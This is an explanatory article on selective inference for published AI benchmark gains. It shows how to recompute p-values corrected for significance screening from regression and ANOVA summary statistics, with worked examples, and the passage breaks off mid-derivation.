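# Can a reviewer recompute valid p-values for published AI evaluation gains from summary statistics alone?

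## Why a p-value misleads when only significant gains are published

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks on which researchers score AI models, usually by the share of correct answers. A benchmark gain is the difference between two such scores, either for a new model and an old one or for one model with and without a change to its training or prompt. Developers cite gains as evidence that a change works, and safety researchers likewise cite a lower rate of harmful answers as evidence that a safeguard works. Some authors also report the gain's p-value, which measures how surprising the result would be if the change did nothing.

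A p-value keeps its usual meaning only if the researchers would have reported the result whatever the p-value turned out to be. Selective inference, a branch of statistics, corrects p-values when this condition fails. *Valid F-screening in linear regression* (McGough, Witten and Kessler, 2026) shows how to make this correction for one common kind of analysis using only the numbers in an ordinary results table.

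### Why a score has a standard error

Suppose model A answers 50 of 100 true-or-false questions correctly and model B answers 52. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) uses this example to show that B is not reliably better, even if each model always gives the same answer to the same question. The 100 questions are a sample from a much larger supply of similar questions, and another sample would contain a few more or a few fewer that A happens to know. For a model that is right half the time, the number of correct answers out of 100 has a standard deviation of 5, so a difference of 2 is unremarkable.

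The standard error of a score is the typical size of this sampling wobble. For a benchmark of $N$ independent questions, each marked right or wrong, and a score $s$ written as a proportion, it is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{s(1-s)}{N}}$$

If two models' scores have standard errors $\text{SE}_A$ and $\text{SE}_B$, the standard error of their difference is $\sqrt{\text{SE}_A^2 + \text{SE}_B^2}$, and the difference divided by its standard error is the z-score. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) compares two fictional models. On MATH, a set of 5,000 mathematics problems, they score 65.5% and 63.0%, each with a standard error of 0.7 points, so the gap of 2.5 points is about 2.5 times its own standard error. On HumanEval, a coding benchmark with only 164 questions, the gap is wider, at 3.1 points, but the scores have standard errors of 3.2 and 3.0 points. That gap is only 0.7 times its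 standard error, which makes it much weaker evidence of a difference between the models than the smaller gap on MATH.

Wang calculates that two models scoring around 50% on HumanEval must differ by 11 points for this simple comparison to reach the usual significance threshold. Larger benchmarks help, but *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing models, says a 2-point gap on a few thousand questions is often within the noise.

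All this assumes that readers care about the wider population of questions. *New Report* (February 2026), from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", which is performance on the exact questions in the benchmark, from "generalized accuracy", which is performance on the larger population of similar questions. A model can be significantly better on benchmark accuracy but not on generalized accuracy. Claims about capability or safety are nearly always about generalized accuracy.

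### Null hypotheses, p-values and Type 1 errors

The null hypothesis is that the effect being tested is zero, which here means that the change makes no difference to the model's accuracy on the wider population of questions. Wasserstein and Lazar's *The ASA Statement on p values* (2016) defines the p-value as the probability, under a specified statistical model, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. The p-value is about 0.01 for Miller's 2.5-point gap on MATH and about 0.48 for the HumanEval gap.

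Researchers compare the p-value with a significance level, α, that they fix in advance, usually at 0.05. If the p-value is below α, they reject the null hypothesis and call the result significant. Rejecting a true null hypothesis is a Type 1 error. When the null hypothesis is true, the p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so testing at α = 0.05 produces this error 5% of the time.

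A p-value of 0.01 does not mean that the change has a 1% chance of being useless. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) lists this first among 25 misinterpretations. The paper also stresses that the calculation depends on every assumption in the statistical model, not only the null hypothesis. One of these assumptions is that nobody used the results to decide which analyses to present. If someone did, a p-value can be small for that reason alone.

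### A thousand teams

Suppose 1,000 teams each try a change that leaves a model's true accuracy at 70%. Each team scores the original and changed models on separate random sets of 1,000 questions and tests for an improvement at the 0.05 level. About 50 teams will find a significant improvement by chance, and only those 50 write papers.

Among all the teams, the Type 1 error rate is 5%, just as the test promises. Among the published results it is 100%. Each of the 50 papers carries a correctly calculated p-value below 0.05, and each is wrong. The gains would not look trivial either. The standard error of the difference is about 2 points, so a team needs a gain of roughly 3.4 points to pass, and the 50 published gains would average about 4.2 points. (This is a one-sided test, which looks only for gains. With a two-sided test about 50 teams would again pass, but half of them would have found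 a loss.)

Psychologists have long worried about this. *The "file drawer problem" and tolerance for null results* (Rosenthal, 1979) describes the extreme case in which journals hold the 5% of studies that are Type 1 errors, while the other 95% sit in file drawers at the lab. "File drawer" is now the common name for unpublished null results.

The condition that a result had to meet before anyone reported it is the *selection event*. In the example it is a p-value below 0.05. The *selective Type 1 error* is the chance of wrongly rejecting a true null hypothesis, counted only among the cases that passed the screen:

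$$\Pr(\text{reject the null} \mid \text{the null is true and the result passed the screen})$$

Fithian, Sun and Taylor (2014), in *Optimal Inference After Model Selection*, proposed controlling this error rate, on the principle that "the answer must be valid, given that the question was asked." In their example, which has a looser screen, researchers set aside every estimate less than one standard error from zero and run an ordinary two-sided test at 0.05 on the rest. With 1,000 true nulls, about 317 would pass the screen and the test would reject about 50 of those, for a selective error rate of 16%. Reducing that rate to 5% would require raising the cut-off from 1.96 standard errors to 2.41. An ordinary p-value therefore misleads more as the screen gets stricter, and most when the screen is identical to the final test.

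This rate is different from the share of published claims that are false. If another 1,000 teams make changes that really do help, and their tests detect the improvement 80% of the time, 850 papers appear, of which 50, or about 6%, are wrong. The selective Type 1 error is still 100%, because it is calculated only over the useless changes that were published, all of which were reported as successes. A reader would be right to believe most of the 850 papers, but "p < 0.05" would not help identify which ones, since they all report it. A *selective p-value*, calculated conditional on the selection event, helps somewhat because, for true nulls among the reported results, it is again equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1.

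Selection in real literatures is less extreme than in Rosenthal's scenario, but it is still strong. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (Lee, 2026) cites a comparison in psychology between standard papers and registered reports, which journals commit to publishing whatever the outcome. Results were positive in 96% of the 152 standard papers and 44% of the 71 registered reports. Some of that difference may come from researchers choosing riskier hypotheses for registered reports, but the hypotheses would have to be much riskier to explain all of it.

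Lee cites an example closer to AI, a review by McGreivy and Hakim of 82 articles on using machine learning to solve the equations of fluid flow. In 93% of the articles, the authors claimed to beat standard numerical methods. McGreivy and Hakim concluded that researchers almost never publish when machine learning loses. They also found that 79% of the claims of superiority relied on comparisons with weak baselines, a separate fault that no adjustment to a p-value can fix.

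### How to read a regression printout

The method of McGough and colleagues applies to linear regression, which predicts an outcome from a weighted sum of variables called predictors. Suppose a researcher has benchmark scores for 43 models and wants to know whether a new training method helps. Larger models tend to score higher, so the researcher regresses the score on both training method (0 for old, 1 for new) and model size (in doublings of the number of parameters). Statistical software would then print something like the following, with invented figures.

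| Line of the printout | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Observations, $n$ | 43 | Rows of data: here models, not benchmark questions |
| Predictors, $p$ | 2 | Training method and size |
| Coefficient for training method | 4.03 (standard error 1.83) | Estimated gain in points from the new method, at equal size |
| t for training method | 2.20 (p-value 0.034) | The coefficient divided by its standard error |
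| Coefficient for size | 0.75 (standard error 0.50) | Estimated gain in points per doubling, for the same training method |
| t for size | 1.50 (p-value 0.14) | The coefficient divided by its standard error |
| R² | 0.1507 | Share of the variance in scores that the two predictors account for |
| Residual standard error | 6.0 | Typical distance, in points, between a model's score and its predicted score |
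| Overall F | 3.55 (p-value 0.038) | Test of the null hypothesis that both coefficients are zero |

The letter $p$ here stands for the number of predictors and is unrelated to the p-value. The printout also includes an intercept, the predicted score when every predictor is zero, which is not counted in $p$ or tested by the overall F-test. R's "residual standard error" is called "Root MSE" in Stata. UCLA's *regression analysis* annotates a Stata printout line by line, and *Interlude*, a chapter of statistics notes, does the same for R. R also prints the residual degrees of freedom, $n - p - 1$, which is 40 in the invented example.

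The t for training method concerns one coefficient. The overall F concerns the regression as a whole, and a significant F shows only that at least one coefficient differs from zero, without showing which. *From Calculation to Adjudication* (2024), a study of language models as judges of mathematical answers, gives the formula that connects it to R²:

$$F = \frac{R^2}{1-R^2} \cdot \frac{n-p-1}{p} = \frac{0.1507}{0.8493} \cdot \frac{40}{2} \approx 3.55$$

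Because the lines depend on one another, a reader can often fill in a missing figure or catch a wrong one. *The Token Tax* (2025) has a real table of this type. It reports regressions of models' accuracy on "fertility", the number of tokens a model's tokenizer uses per word, across languages. For the model Aya23 35B on elementary mathematics, the slope is −0.079, its standard error is 0.019, t is −4.058 and R² is 0.523. With one predictor, the overall F equals t squared, about 16.5, and the formula gives $n$ = 17, although the caption mentions 16 languages.

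*Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026) is closer to the invented example. It regressed task success on model size across 19 open models and got an R² of 0.088. Adding the training regime (base, chain-of-thought or reasoning) raised R² to 0.889. With one row per model and two predictors to code the three regimes, the overall F rises from 1.6, which is far from significant, to about 40.

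Now suppose the researcher with 43 models would have dropped the whole regression if the overall F-test had not rejected at 0.05. McGough and colleagues use the term *F-screening* for testing single coefficients only if the overall F-test has rejected. The selection event is the rejection, and the ordinary p-value of 0.034 for training method does not account for it. With a single predictor, the overall F-test and the t-test are the same test, so every true null that passes the screen becomes a false discovery, as with the thousand teams. With more predictors the problem is smaller, but McGough and colleagues show by simulation that it remains.

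### What a reviewer has to work with

A reviewer of a published gain typically has a table and often cannot get the raw data. McGough and colleagues designed their correction for this situation. They add that readers typically cannot tell whether researchers would have included an analysis if its overall test had failed, and that a failed analysis may never be reported.

Wasserstein and Lazar hold that nobody can draw valid conclusions from p-values without at least knowing how many analyses the researchers ran, which ones, and how they chose what to report. Conditioning on the selection event requires less information. To correct one of the 50 papers, a reviewer has to know that it would have gone unpublished if its p-value had been above 0.05, but not that 950 other teams exist. Fithian and colleagues count it as a major advantage of their approach that the analyst can consider one model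 at a time, however many there are.

To correct for selection, a reviewer needs to know the rule that decided which results were published, and authors seldom state it. Sometimes the table shows that results did not have to be significant to be included. *The Token Tax* covers 50 regressions and includes plainly null ones, such as a p-value of 0.552 for Claude Sonnet 3.5 on elementary mathematics. If all 50 would have been reported whatever they showed, their ordinary p-values need no correction for selection. In other cases, results were selected by a different rule. Miller describes a "highest number is best" mentality in AI evaluation, in which developers print the top score in bold without necessarily testing it for significance. A correction that assumes selection at p < 0.05 would be wrong there, because the score was chosen for being the highest among many models.

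A recomputed p-value for a published AI gain is reliable only if the formula is valid for the kind of data that produced the gain, the paper reports the figures the formula needs, and statistical significance determined whether the gain was published.

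## How to compute a selective p-value from regression output

In F-screening, the researcher first runs the overall F-test at a significance level α0, called the *screening level*. The researcher then tests one coefficient, or a group of coefficients picked in advance, only if the F-test rejects.

Textbooks have recommended this routine for about ninety years. McGough and colleagues quote the statistician R. A. Fisher, who wrote in 1935 that crop varieties whose yields fail the overall test "will not often need to be considered further". They also quote E. F. Lindquist, who in a 1940 textbook called it "decidedly improper" to test individual differences after such a failure. But when the overall test passes, researchers mistakenly run the second test without accounting for the first.

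### Why the ordinary test fails after the screen

Suppose a regression has two uncorrelated predictors whose estimated coefficients, $y_1$ and $y_2$, each have a known standard error of 1. The overall test at 0.05 rejects when $y_1^2 + y_2^2$ is at least 5.99, so the samples that pass lie on or outside a circle of radius 2.45. The ordinary test of the first coefficient rejects when $y_1$ is more than 1.96 from zero.

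If both true coefficients are zero, 5% of samples land outside the circle. Because those samples are all far from the centre, $y_1$ is beyond 1.96 in about half of them. A test that should falsely reject 5% of the time therefore does so about 50% of the time among the results that anyone sees.

The remedy is to find which values of $y_1$ would have passed the screen, given the observed $y_2$. If $y_2$ is 3, the point is outside the circle for any $y_1$, so passing the screen gives no information about $y_1$ and the cut-off stays at 1.96. If $y_2$ is 0, only samples with $|y_1|$ above 2.45 pass, and the cut-off must be 3.38 to reject 5% of them.

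In a real regression, the researcher has to estimate the error variance from the same data, using the variation that the regression leaves unexplained. This estimate is in the denominator of both the overall F and the t for each coefficient. When it happens to be small, the sample is more likely to pass the screen, and the t values for every coefficient are inflated.

Standard corrections for multiple testing do not help because they control a different error rate. McGough and colleagues give the example of 100 researchers who each study predictors with no effect. All of them use closed testing, which rejects a hypothesis only if every combination of hypotheses containing it is also rejected. Five researchers reject the overall null hypothesis, and four of those five then reject the null hypothesis for the coefficient of interest. Only 5% of the researchers make any false claim, which is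 the rate closed testing is designed to maintain, but the selective Type 1 error rate among the five who tested the coefficient is 80%.

### What the method holds fixed

Recalculating the p-value among only the samples that pass the screen would correct for selection, but the result depends on the true values of the other coefficients, which are unknown. The screen distorts the p-value little if those coefficients are large, because nearly every sample passes, and severely if they are zero, because few do.

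McGough and colleagues get round this by conditioning on more than the screen. Measure the outcome $Y$ from its mean, so that the intercept drops out, and split its total sum of squares into three parts:

$$S_{\text{total}} = S_{\text{others}} + S_{\text{added}} + S_{\text{residual}}$$

$S_{\text{others}}$ is the variation that the other predictors account for by themselves, $S_{\text{added}}$ is the extra that the tested predictor brings, and $S_{\text{residual}}$ is what remains. In geometric terms, $S_{\text{total}}$ is the squared length of $Y$, and $S_{\text{others}}$ is the squared length of its projection on the other predictors. With $\nu = n-p-1$ residual degrees of freedom, both tests are ratios of these parts:

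$$F = \frac{\nu}{p}\cdot\frac{S_{\text{others}} + S_{\text{added}}}{S_{\text{residual}}}, \qquad t^2 = \nu\cdot\frac{S_{\text{added}}}{S_{\text{residual}}}$$

We now compare the observed sample only with samples that have the same $S_{\text{total}}$ and the same $S_{\text{others}}$. This also fixes the sum of the remaining two parts, so only the split between them is random.

When the tested coefficient is zero, only the distribution of $S_{\text{others}}$ depends on the unknown coefficients, so holding $S_{\text{others}}$ fixed removes them. Holding $S_{\text{total}}$ fixed removes the unknown error variance σ². Under the null hypothesis, $S_{\text{added}}$ and $S_{\text{residual}}$ are each σ² times a chi-squared variable (a sum of squared standard normal variables), so σ² cancels from their ratio, and that ratio is independent of their sum. The split between $S_{\text{added}}$ and $S_{\text{residual}}$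 therefore has a known distribution. McGough and colleagues take this step from Fithian and colleagues.

Their Theorem 2.1 states that the resulting p-value controls the selective Type 1 error exactly. When the tested coefficient is truly zero,

$$\Pr(\text{selective p-value} \le \alpha \mid \text{the overall test rejected}) = \alpha$$

for every α between 0 and 1. The proof is short. Fix the two lengths and look only at samples that pass. The selective p-value is a tail probability, computed from the very distribution that the test statistic follows in those samples, so it is uniform between 0 and 1. This holds for every pair of lengths. Averaging over all the pairs that occur among screened samples leaves it uniform.

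Proposition 2.1 turns the p-value into something a computer can calculate. Let $W$ and $Z$ be independent chi-squared variables with $m$ and $\nu$ degrees of freedom, where $m$ is the number of coefficients under test, and write $a$ for $S_{\text{total}}$ and $d$ for $S_{\text{others}}$. Then

$$p_{\text{sel}} = \Pr\left(\frac{W}{Z} \ge \frac{S_{\text{added}}}{S_{\text{residual}}} \;\middle|\; \frac{aW + dZ}{(a-d)Z} \ge c\right), \qquad c = \frac{pF^*}{\nu}$$

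where $F^*$ is the value that the overall F had to reach, the $1-\alpha_0$ quantile of the F distribution with $p$ and $\nu$ degrees of freedom. The condition after the bar is the screen, rewritten in terms of $W$ and $Z$.

The October 2025 version of the paper did not fix the length of $Y$, so its formula still contained σ² and required an estimate adjusted for the screen. The May 2026 version needs no estimate of σ². A 2019 method by Heller, Meir and Chatterjee instead assumes that the variance is known and screens with a chi-squared test rather than an F-test. The revised paper also proves that the test is consistent, meaning that if the tested coefficient differs from zero, the chance of detecting it approaches 1 as the sample grows.

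### A formula for one coefficient

McGough and colleagues approximate the probability in Proposition 2.1 by simulation. For a single coefficient, the probability also has a closed form, derived below from their result.

Let $D = d/a$, the share of the variance that the other predictors account for alone. This is simply the R² that the regression would have had without the tested predictor, and a reader can recover it from the printout:

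$$D = R^2 - \frac{t^2(1-R^2)}{\nu}$$

Dividing the top and bottom of the screening condition by $aZ$ turns it into $(W/Z + D)/(1-D) \ge c$, which rearranges to

$$\frac{W}{Z} \ge q, \qquad q = c - (1+c)D$$

The screen is therefore nothing more than a minimum value for $W/Z$, the same quantity that the test uses. With one coefficient, $\nu W/Z$ is the square of a t-distributed variable $T_\nu$, so

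$$p_{\text{sel}} = \begin{cases} p_{\text{ord}} & \text{if } q \le 0 \\[4pt] \dfrac{p_{\text{ord}}}{\Pr\left(|T_\nu| \ge \sqrt{\nu q}\right)} & \text{if } q > 0 \end{cases}$$

where $p_{\text{ord}}$ is the ordinary two-sided p-value. The denominator is the chance of passing the screen for a useless predictor, given how much the others explain. The residual standard error has dropped out, because it scales $a$ and $d$ equally. A spreadsheet is enough for the calculation: in Excel, F.INV.RT gives $F^*$ and T.DIST.2T gives both t probabilities.

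Two example regressions each have 4 predictors, 200 residual degrees of freedom and a t of 2.5 for the tested coefficient, which gives an ordinary p-value of 0.013. The overall F is 3 in one and 6 in the other. With α0 = 0.05, $F^*$ is 2.417 and $c$ is 0.0483 in both.

| Quantity | Overall F = 3 | Overall F = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| R², from $pF/(pF+\nu)$ | 0.0566 | 0.1071 |
| $D$ | 0.0271 | 0.0792 |
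| $q$ | 0.0199 | −0.0347 |
| $\sqrt{\nu q}$ | 1.995 | not needed |
| Chance of passing for a useless predictor | 0.047 | 1 |
| Selective p-value | 0.28 | 0.013 |

The difference comes from the other three predictors. Suppose the tested predictor had added nothing, so that its sum of squares had gone to the residual. In the regression with an overall F of 6, F would have been 4.30, still well above the screen's threshold of 2.417. The other predictors pass the screen by themselves, so passing it gives no information about the tested one. In the regression with an overall F of 3, F would have fallen to 1.39 and the analysis would not have been published. It was published only because the tested predictor did well. A predictor with no real effect that did well enough for the analysis to pass the screen would reach a t of 2.5 or more 28% of the time.

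Between these two cases the correction fades quickly. With t still at 2.5, the selective p-value is 0.84 at an overall F of 2.5, 0.087 at 3.5 and 0.020 at 4. A rearrangement of $q \le 0$ gives the point at which no correction is necessary:

$$F \ge F^*\left(1 + \frac{t^2}{\nu}\right) + \frac{t^2}{p}$$

which is 4.05 in this example. At the other extreme, when F only just equals $F^*$, the selective p-value is 1 however large t is. Any smaller contribution from the tested predictor would have failed the screen, so the data have nothing left to add.

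The invented regression of 43 models' benchmark scores comes close to this, since its overall F of 3.55 was only just above the required 3.23. For training method, $D$ is 0.048, $q$ is 0.106 and the chance of passing is 0.046, so the ordinary p-value of 0.034 becomes about 0.73. For model size, the ordinary p-value of 0.14 becomes 0.70. A reader who knows about the screen therefore has almost no evidence either way about whether the training method helps.

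Very small p-values remain significant after the correction. The correction is largest when the other predictors explain nothing. With 4 predictors and 200 residual degrees of freedom, it can then multiply the ordinary p-value by about 465, so an ordinary p-value below 0.0001 stays below 0.05 after correction, whatever the R². With a single predictor, $D$ is zero and the formula reduces to dividing the ordinary p-value by α0.

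### Several coefficients at once, and comparisons of groups

The same argument works when the hypothesis covers $m$ coefficients together. The t statistic gives way to the F statistic for those coefficients, $F_M$, and

$$D = R^2 - \frac{mF_M(1-R^2)}{\nu}, \qquad p_{\text{sel}} = \frac{\Pr(F_{m,\nu} \ge F_M)}{\Pr(F_{m,\nu} \ge \nu q/m)}$$

where $F_{m,\nu}$ is a variable with the F distribution on $m$ and $\nu$ degrees of freedom. If $q$ is not positive, the denominator is 1.

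*Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* reports a regression across 19 open models that can serve as an example. The tested pair of predictors is the training regime, and $D$ is the R² of 0.088 from model size alone. Nothing suggests that the researchers screened this result, but suppose they had screened it at 0.05. A useless pair of predictors would have passed with a probability of about 0.045, so the correction multiplies the p-value by 22. This raises it from roughly 1 in 7 million to 1 in 330,000, which still supports the conclusion that the training regime matters.

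Many papers report no regression, only a mean and a standard deviation for each of several groups. The usual analysis is then a one-way analysis of variance (ANOVA), which is a regression on group membership. Its overall F-test, called the omnibus test, checks whether all the group means are equal, and post hoc tests then compare particular pairs. Researchers often run the post hoc tests only if the omnibus test rejects, so F-screening is most common in ANOVA.

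McGough and colleagues show that a reader can rebuild everything from the size $n_k$, mean $\bar y_k$ and standard deviation $s_k$ of each of the $K$ groups. With $n$ observations in all and an overall mean of $\bar y$, calculate the variation between and within groups:

$$SSB = \sum_k n_k(\bar y_k - \bar y)^2, \qquad SSW = \sum_k (n_k-1)s_k^2$$

Then, for a comparison of groups 1 and 2,

$$R^2 = \frac{SSB}{SSB+SSW}, \qquad t^2 = \frac{(n-K)(\bar y_1-\bar y_2)^2}{SSW\,(1/n_1+1/n_2)}$$

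and the closed form applies with $p = K-1$ and $\nu = n-K$. If a paper prints the standard error of each mean instead of the standard deviation, multiplying it by $\sqrt{n_k}$ gives $s_k$.

Suppose a team tries three prompts on a model, each on its own random set of 50 tasks, and a grader scores every answer from 0 to 100. The mean scores are 60, 63 and 68, with a standard deviation of 15 for each prompt. The between-group sum of squares (SSB) is 1,633 and the within-group sum of squares (SSW) is 33,075, so R² is 0.047 and the overall F is 3.63, with a p-value of 0.029. The best prompt beats the worst by 8 points, which gives a t of 2.67 and an ordinary p-value of 0.0085.

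If the team would have dropped the comparison after a failed omnibus test, the selective p-value is 0.54. The middle prompt scored almost exactly halfway between the other two, so it contributed almost nothing to the overall F ($D$ = 0.001). The result passed the omnibus test because of the difference between the other two prompts, which is the same difference the post hoc test evaluates.

The number of predictors, $p$, is easy to get wrong. Three groups need only two predictors besides the intercept, although McGough and colleagues write the model with one indicator per group. Entering 3 for $p$ in the prompt example would give an overall F of 2.40, below the required 2.67, and the published analysis would wrongly appear to have failed its screen.

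### The published formula and the software

Proposition 3.1 in the paper gives a method for computing the selective p-value from regression output. The method uses R², the residual standard error and the F statistic for the tested coefficients to calculate the total sum of squares and the part due to the other predictors, which are then used in Proposition 2.1.

Anyone who codes it from the May 2026 text should check Equation 20. The equation appears to multiply $F_M$ by $(n-p-1)/m$, and the proof repeats this, but definitions 4 and 11 require $m/(n-p-1)$. The October 2025 version has the correct fraction. With a t of 2.5 and 200 residual degrees of freedom, the threshold for $W/Z$ should be 6.25/200, or 0.031. Inverting the fraction would raise the threshold to 1,250, which $W/Z$ would practically never reach, so every selective p-value would come out as zero.

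The authors also provide an R package, lmFScreen, on GitHub. Its main function takes the raw data and returns selective p-values, confidence intervals and point estimates alongside the ordinary ones. For published results, a separate function, `psel_retro`, takes the sample size, the number of predictors, R², the residual standard error and the t statistic, according to lmFScreen's *Retrospective Selective P-Value Based on Summary Statistics*. Its α0 defaults to 0.05, which the user can change.

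The function simulates a million draws at a time and keeps those that satisfy the screening condition. It repeats this until it has at least 1,000 usable draws, up to a limit of 100 rounds. If it finds none, it returns a missing value with a warning. The documentation still describes the older approach, in which the function fills in an adjusted estimate of the error variance if the user doesn't supply one. The function's output may therefore differ slightly from the exact answer, even apart from simulation noise.

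The documentation's worked example uses R's built-in data set of 32 cars to test whether horsepower helps predict fuel economy once weight is in the regression. `psel_retro` gives a selective p-value of 0.001465, and the function that uses the raw data gives 0.00159. The documentation attributes the difference to simulation error. The closed form supports this explanation. Weight alone explains about 75% of the variance, so $q$ is negative and the selective p-value equals the ordinary one, 0.00145.

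The package overview could mislead, because it says to square R's `sigma` to get the residual standard error and describes the last input as an F statistic. The version to follow is on the function's own page, which uses `sigma` unsquared and a t statistic.

### Confidence intervals and corrected estimates

A screen also biases the size of a published effect, so a reviewer would like a corrected estimate and confidence interval as well as a p-value, but `psel_retro` returns neither. McGough and colleagues say that confidence intervals cannot be computed retrospectively, and they say much the same about point estimates in the October 2025 version.

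A 95% interval contains every value $b$ that a test at 0.05 would not reject as the true coefficient, so building one requires testing values other than zero. To test such a value, the method subtracts $b$ times the tested predictor from the outcome and analyzes the remainder. But the screen applied to the original outcome. The formula for the p-value therefore contains the tested predictor's own column of data, which R², the residual standard error and the t statistic do not determine.

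This is right about those three figures, but the conclusion looks too strong for a full printout, which also gives the coefficient $\hat\beta$ and its standard error SE. When the terms of the formula are multiplied out, the column of data enters only through the part of its variation that is unrelated to the other predictors, and that equals the squared ratio of the residual standard error to SE. The test of $b$ then needs only printed figures. Let $t_b = (\hat\beta-b)/\text{SE}$, and for a t-distributed $T$ with $\nu$ degrees of freedom let

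$$x = T\sqrt{\frac{\nu+t_b^2}{\nu+T^2}}$$

A value of $T$ passes the screen if

$$pF - t^2 + \left(x + \frac{b}{\text{SE}}\right)^2 \ge c\left(\nu + t_b^2 - x^2\right)$$

and the selective p-value for $b$ is the probability that $|T|$ is at least $|t_b|$, given that $T$ passes. With $b = 0$ this is the closed form again.

For the training method in the 43-model example, the ordinary 95% interval runs from 0.3 to 7.7 points. The selective interval runs from about −1.5 to 7.4, so it includes zero, as the selective p-value of 0.73 implies. McGough and colleagues define the corrected point estimate as the most likely value given that the result passed the screen. It depends on the same printed figures. A reviewer who wants the selective interval or the corrected estimate from a printout has to write the code, because the package computes them only from raw data.

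### What the calculation assumes

The guarantee in Theorem 2.1 is exact only under certain conditions, some of which come with any linear regression.

- The errors follow a normal distribution. The authors' simulations suggest that moderate departures do little harm, but in an ANOVA design the p-value behaved erratically when the outcome could take only two values.
- The observations are independent. If the three prompts in the example had all run on the same 50 tasks, the scores would be linked and the calculation would not apply.
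- The errors have the same variance throughout. With unequal variances in three groups, the simulated selective p-values were somewhat too small, though much less so than the ordinary ones.
- The researcher chose the hypothesis in advance. If they looked at all four coefficients and wrote up the most significant, that is a further selection, and the formula does not allow for it. McGough and colleagues leave the combination of their method with corrections for multiple testing to future work.
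- The reader knows the screen. It must have been the overall F-test of this same regression, at a known α0.

The selective p-value is sensitive to the screening threshold. In the example with an overall F of 3 and a t of 2.5, it is 0.28 with a screen at 0.05 and 0.10 with a screen at 0.10. With no screen, the p-value remains the printed 0.013. The screen can't have been at 0.01, because the result would not have passed.

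## Correcting a single reported gain, and whether to condition at all

Most published claims about AI systems rest on a test of one difference, either between a new model and a baseline or between a model with and without a safeguard, rather than on a regression with several predictors. If the team would have published the difference only if it was significant, the screen and the test are the same, as in a regression with one predictor, and the selective p-value is again the ordinary p-value divided by α0.

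Suppose a team reports a gain with a p-value of 0.03 and would not have reported anything above 0.05. The selective p-value is 0.03/0.05, or 0.6. Sixty percent of useless changes that pass this screen have a p-value of 0.03 or lower, so the result hardly distinguishes this change from a useless one. To stay significant at 0.05 after the division, a result needs an ordinary p-value of at most 0.0025, which means a gain of at least 3.02 standard errors instead of 1.96. Miller's fictional 2.5-point gap on MATH, with an ordinary p-value of about 0.012, would have a selective p-value of about 0.24.

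The stricter cut-off also removes many true results. The 850 papers in the earlier example reported 50 useless changes and 800 real improvements. After the division, two or three of the useless changes and only about half of the real improvements are still significant. A gain that fails the corrected test may well be real, but its published p-value adds little evidence beyond the fact that the result passed the screen.

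### Which tests allow the division

Hung and Fithian (2020) derived this rule for z-tests and t-tests. It amounts to rejecting when p is at most α². Sood (2024) extends it in *Selective inference is easier with p-values* to a much wider class of tests, whose p-values he calls selectively dominant.

Ordinary validity is too weak a condition for the division to work. A p-value is valid if, under the null hypothesis, it falls below any level t at most a fraction t of the time. A test could give a useless change a p-value of 0.0025 once in 400 tries and above 0.5 otherwise. This test is valid, and even conservative. But every useless change that passes a 0.05 screen has a p-value of 0.0025, which the division raises only to 0.05, so all of them still count as significant.

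Sood instead compares the p-value with a uniform random number that goes through the same selection. The p-value is selectively dominant if, under the null, it is never more likely than that number to be small, whatever the selection process. He proves that this holds whenever the density of the p-value under the null never decreases between 0 and 1. The corrected p-value is then

$$p_{\text{sel}} = \frac{\int_0^{p} s(x)\,dx}{\int_0^1 s(x)\,dx}$$

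where $s(x)$ is the probability that the team reports a result with p-value $x$. A hard screen has $s(x) = 1$ up to α0 and 0 beyond it, which gives $p/\alpha_0$.

Two-sided tests of a zero difference and F-tests in regression usually qualify, because their p-values are uniform under the null. Sood shows that standard one-sided tests qualify too, as do permutation tests that break ties at random.

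On small benchmarks, p-values can take only a few values, so dividing by 0.05 can give the wrong selective p-value. Suppose two models disagree on 10 questions and the new model is right on all 10. A sign test, which asks how often 10 fair coin flips would come out so one-sided, gives a p-value of 0.002. The next possible values are 0.021, for nine out of 10, and 0.109, for eight. A useless change therefore passes the 0.05 screen only 2.1% of the time, and one in 11 of those passes has the lowest p-value, so the selective p-value is 0.09. Dividing by 0.05 would give 0.04. Sood's theory handles this by adding randomness to the p-value, but published p-values rarely include it. A reviewer should instead divide by the actual chance that a useless change passes, which is 0.021 here.

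Sood argues that the rule also works under p-hacking, in which researchers adjust an analysis until the p-value drops below 0.05. If the change is useless, the resulting p-values tend to fall just under the threshold, which makes the division conservative.

This argument doesn't cover a team that tries a useless change on 20 independent benchmarks and reports only the smallest p-value. That p-value passes the 0.05 screen 64% of the time, and 7.6% of the passes are below 0.0025, rather than the rule's nominal 5%. With 100 benchmarks, 22% of the passes are below 0.0025.

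### When nobody states the screen

Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026) point out in their review of the field, *Inference conditional on selection*, that corrections of this kind need a formal description of the selection. A team that explored informally and wrote up what seemed promising cannot provide one.

For a single comparison, a reviewer can at least give a range. If the team would have published any result, the ordinary p-value stands. If it would have published only below 0.05, the p-value is 20 times larger. A gain with a p-value of 0.03 therefore has a selective p-value somewhere between 0.03 and 0.6, which is too wide to be much use. When the ordinary p-value is 0.0025 or less, the whole range is significant and the reviewer needn't settle the question, unless the screen was even stricter. (A p-value of 0.002 would become 0.2 after a screen at 0.01.)

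A reviewer may find it easier to ask how lenient the screen must have been for the result to stay significant. At the 0.05 level, α0 must have been at least 20 times the reported p-value. For a p-value of 0.01, the reviewer would have to believe that the team would have published the same comparison even if its p-value had been 0.2.

Some teams may publish whenever the new model scores higher, which would fit the "highest number is best" habit that Miller describes. This screen distorts the p-value much less. In a one-sided test, any positive difference has a p-value below 0.5, so α0 is 0.5 and the correction only doubles the p-value. Doubling a one-sided p-value gives the ordinary two-sided one, so a reader who already has the two-sided p-value doesn't need to correct it. Sood shows that even the doubling is unnecessary for the weaker claim that the higher-scoring model is at least as good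 as the other, since a tie no longer counts as an error.

Whether a gain is significant can depend on which of these two screens the reviewer assumes. A gain of 2.2 standard errors has a selective p-value of 0.028 if the team would have published any gain, and 0.56 if it would have published only a significant one.

### Correcting the size of the gain

A screen also exaggerates how large a gain is. Let $z$ be the observed gain and μ the true gain, both in standard errors. Without a screen, $z$ follows a normal distribution around μ. If the team publishes only gains above 1.96 standard errors, readers see a truncated normal distribution, which is the part of the bell curve above 1.96, scaled up so that its total probability is 1. The likelihood of μ becomes

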